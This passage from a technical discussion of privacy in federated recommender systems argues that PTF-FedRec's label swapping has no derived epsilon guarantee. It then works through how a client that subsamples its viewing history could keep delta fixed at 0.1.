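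A swap could have its own privacy guarantee if it worked like randomised response, with a known chance of changing any item's apparent label. PTF-FedRec instead swaps a fixed tenth of the positives, chosen from those with high scores, and Yuan and colleagues derive no ε for this rule.

A client could satisfy the sampling theorem by choosing part of its history before training, never using the rest, and drawing its negatives without consulting the films it left out. If the client kept 10 of 100 films, δ would be 0.1 throughout training, no matter how many scores it uploaded. Its model would have to learn a person's taste from ten films, and each film in the history would still have a one in ten chance of being used.
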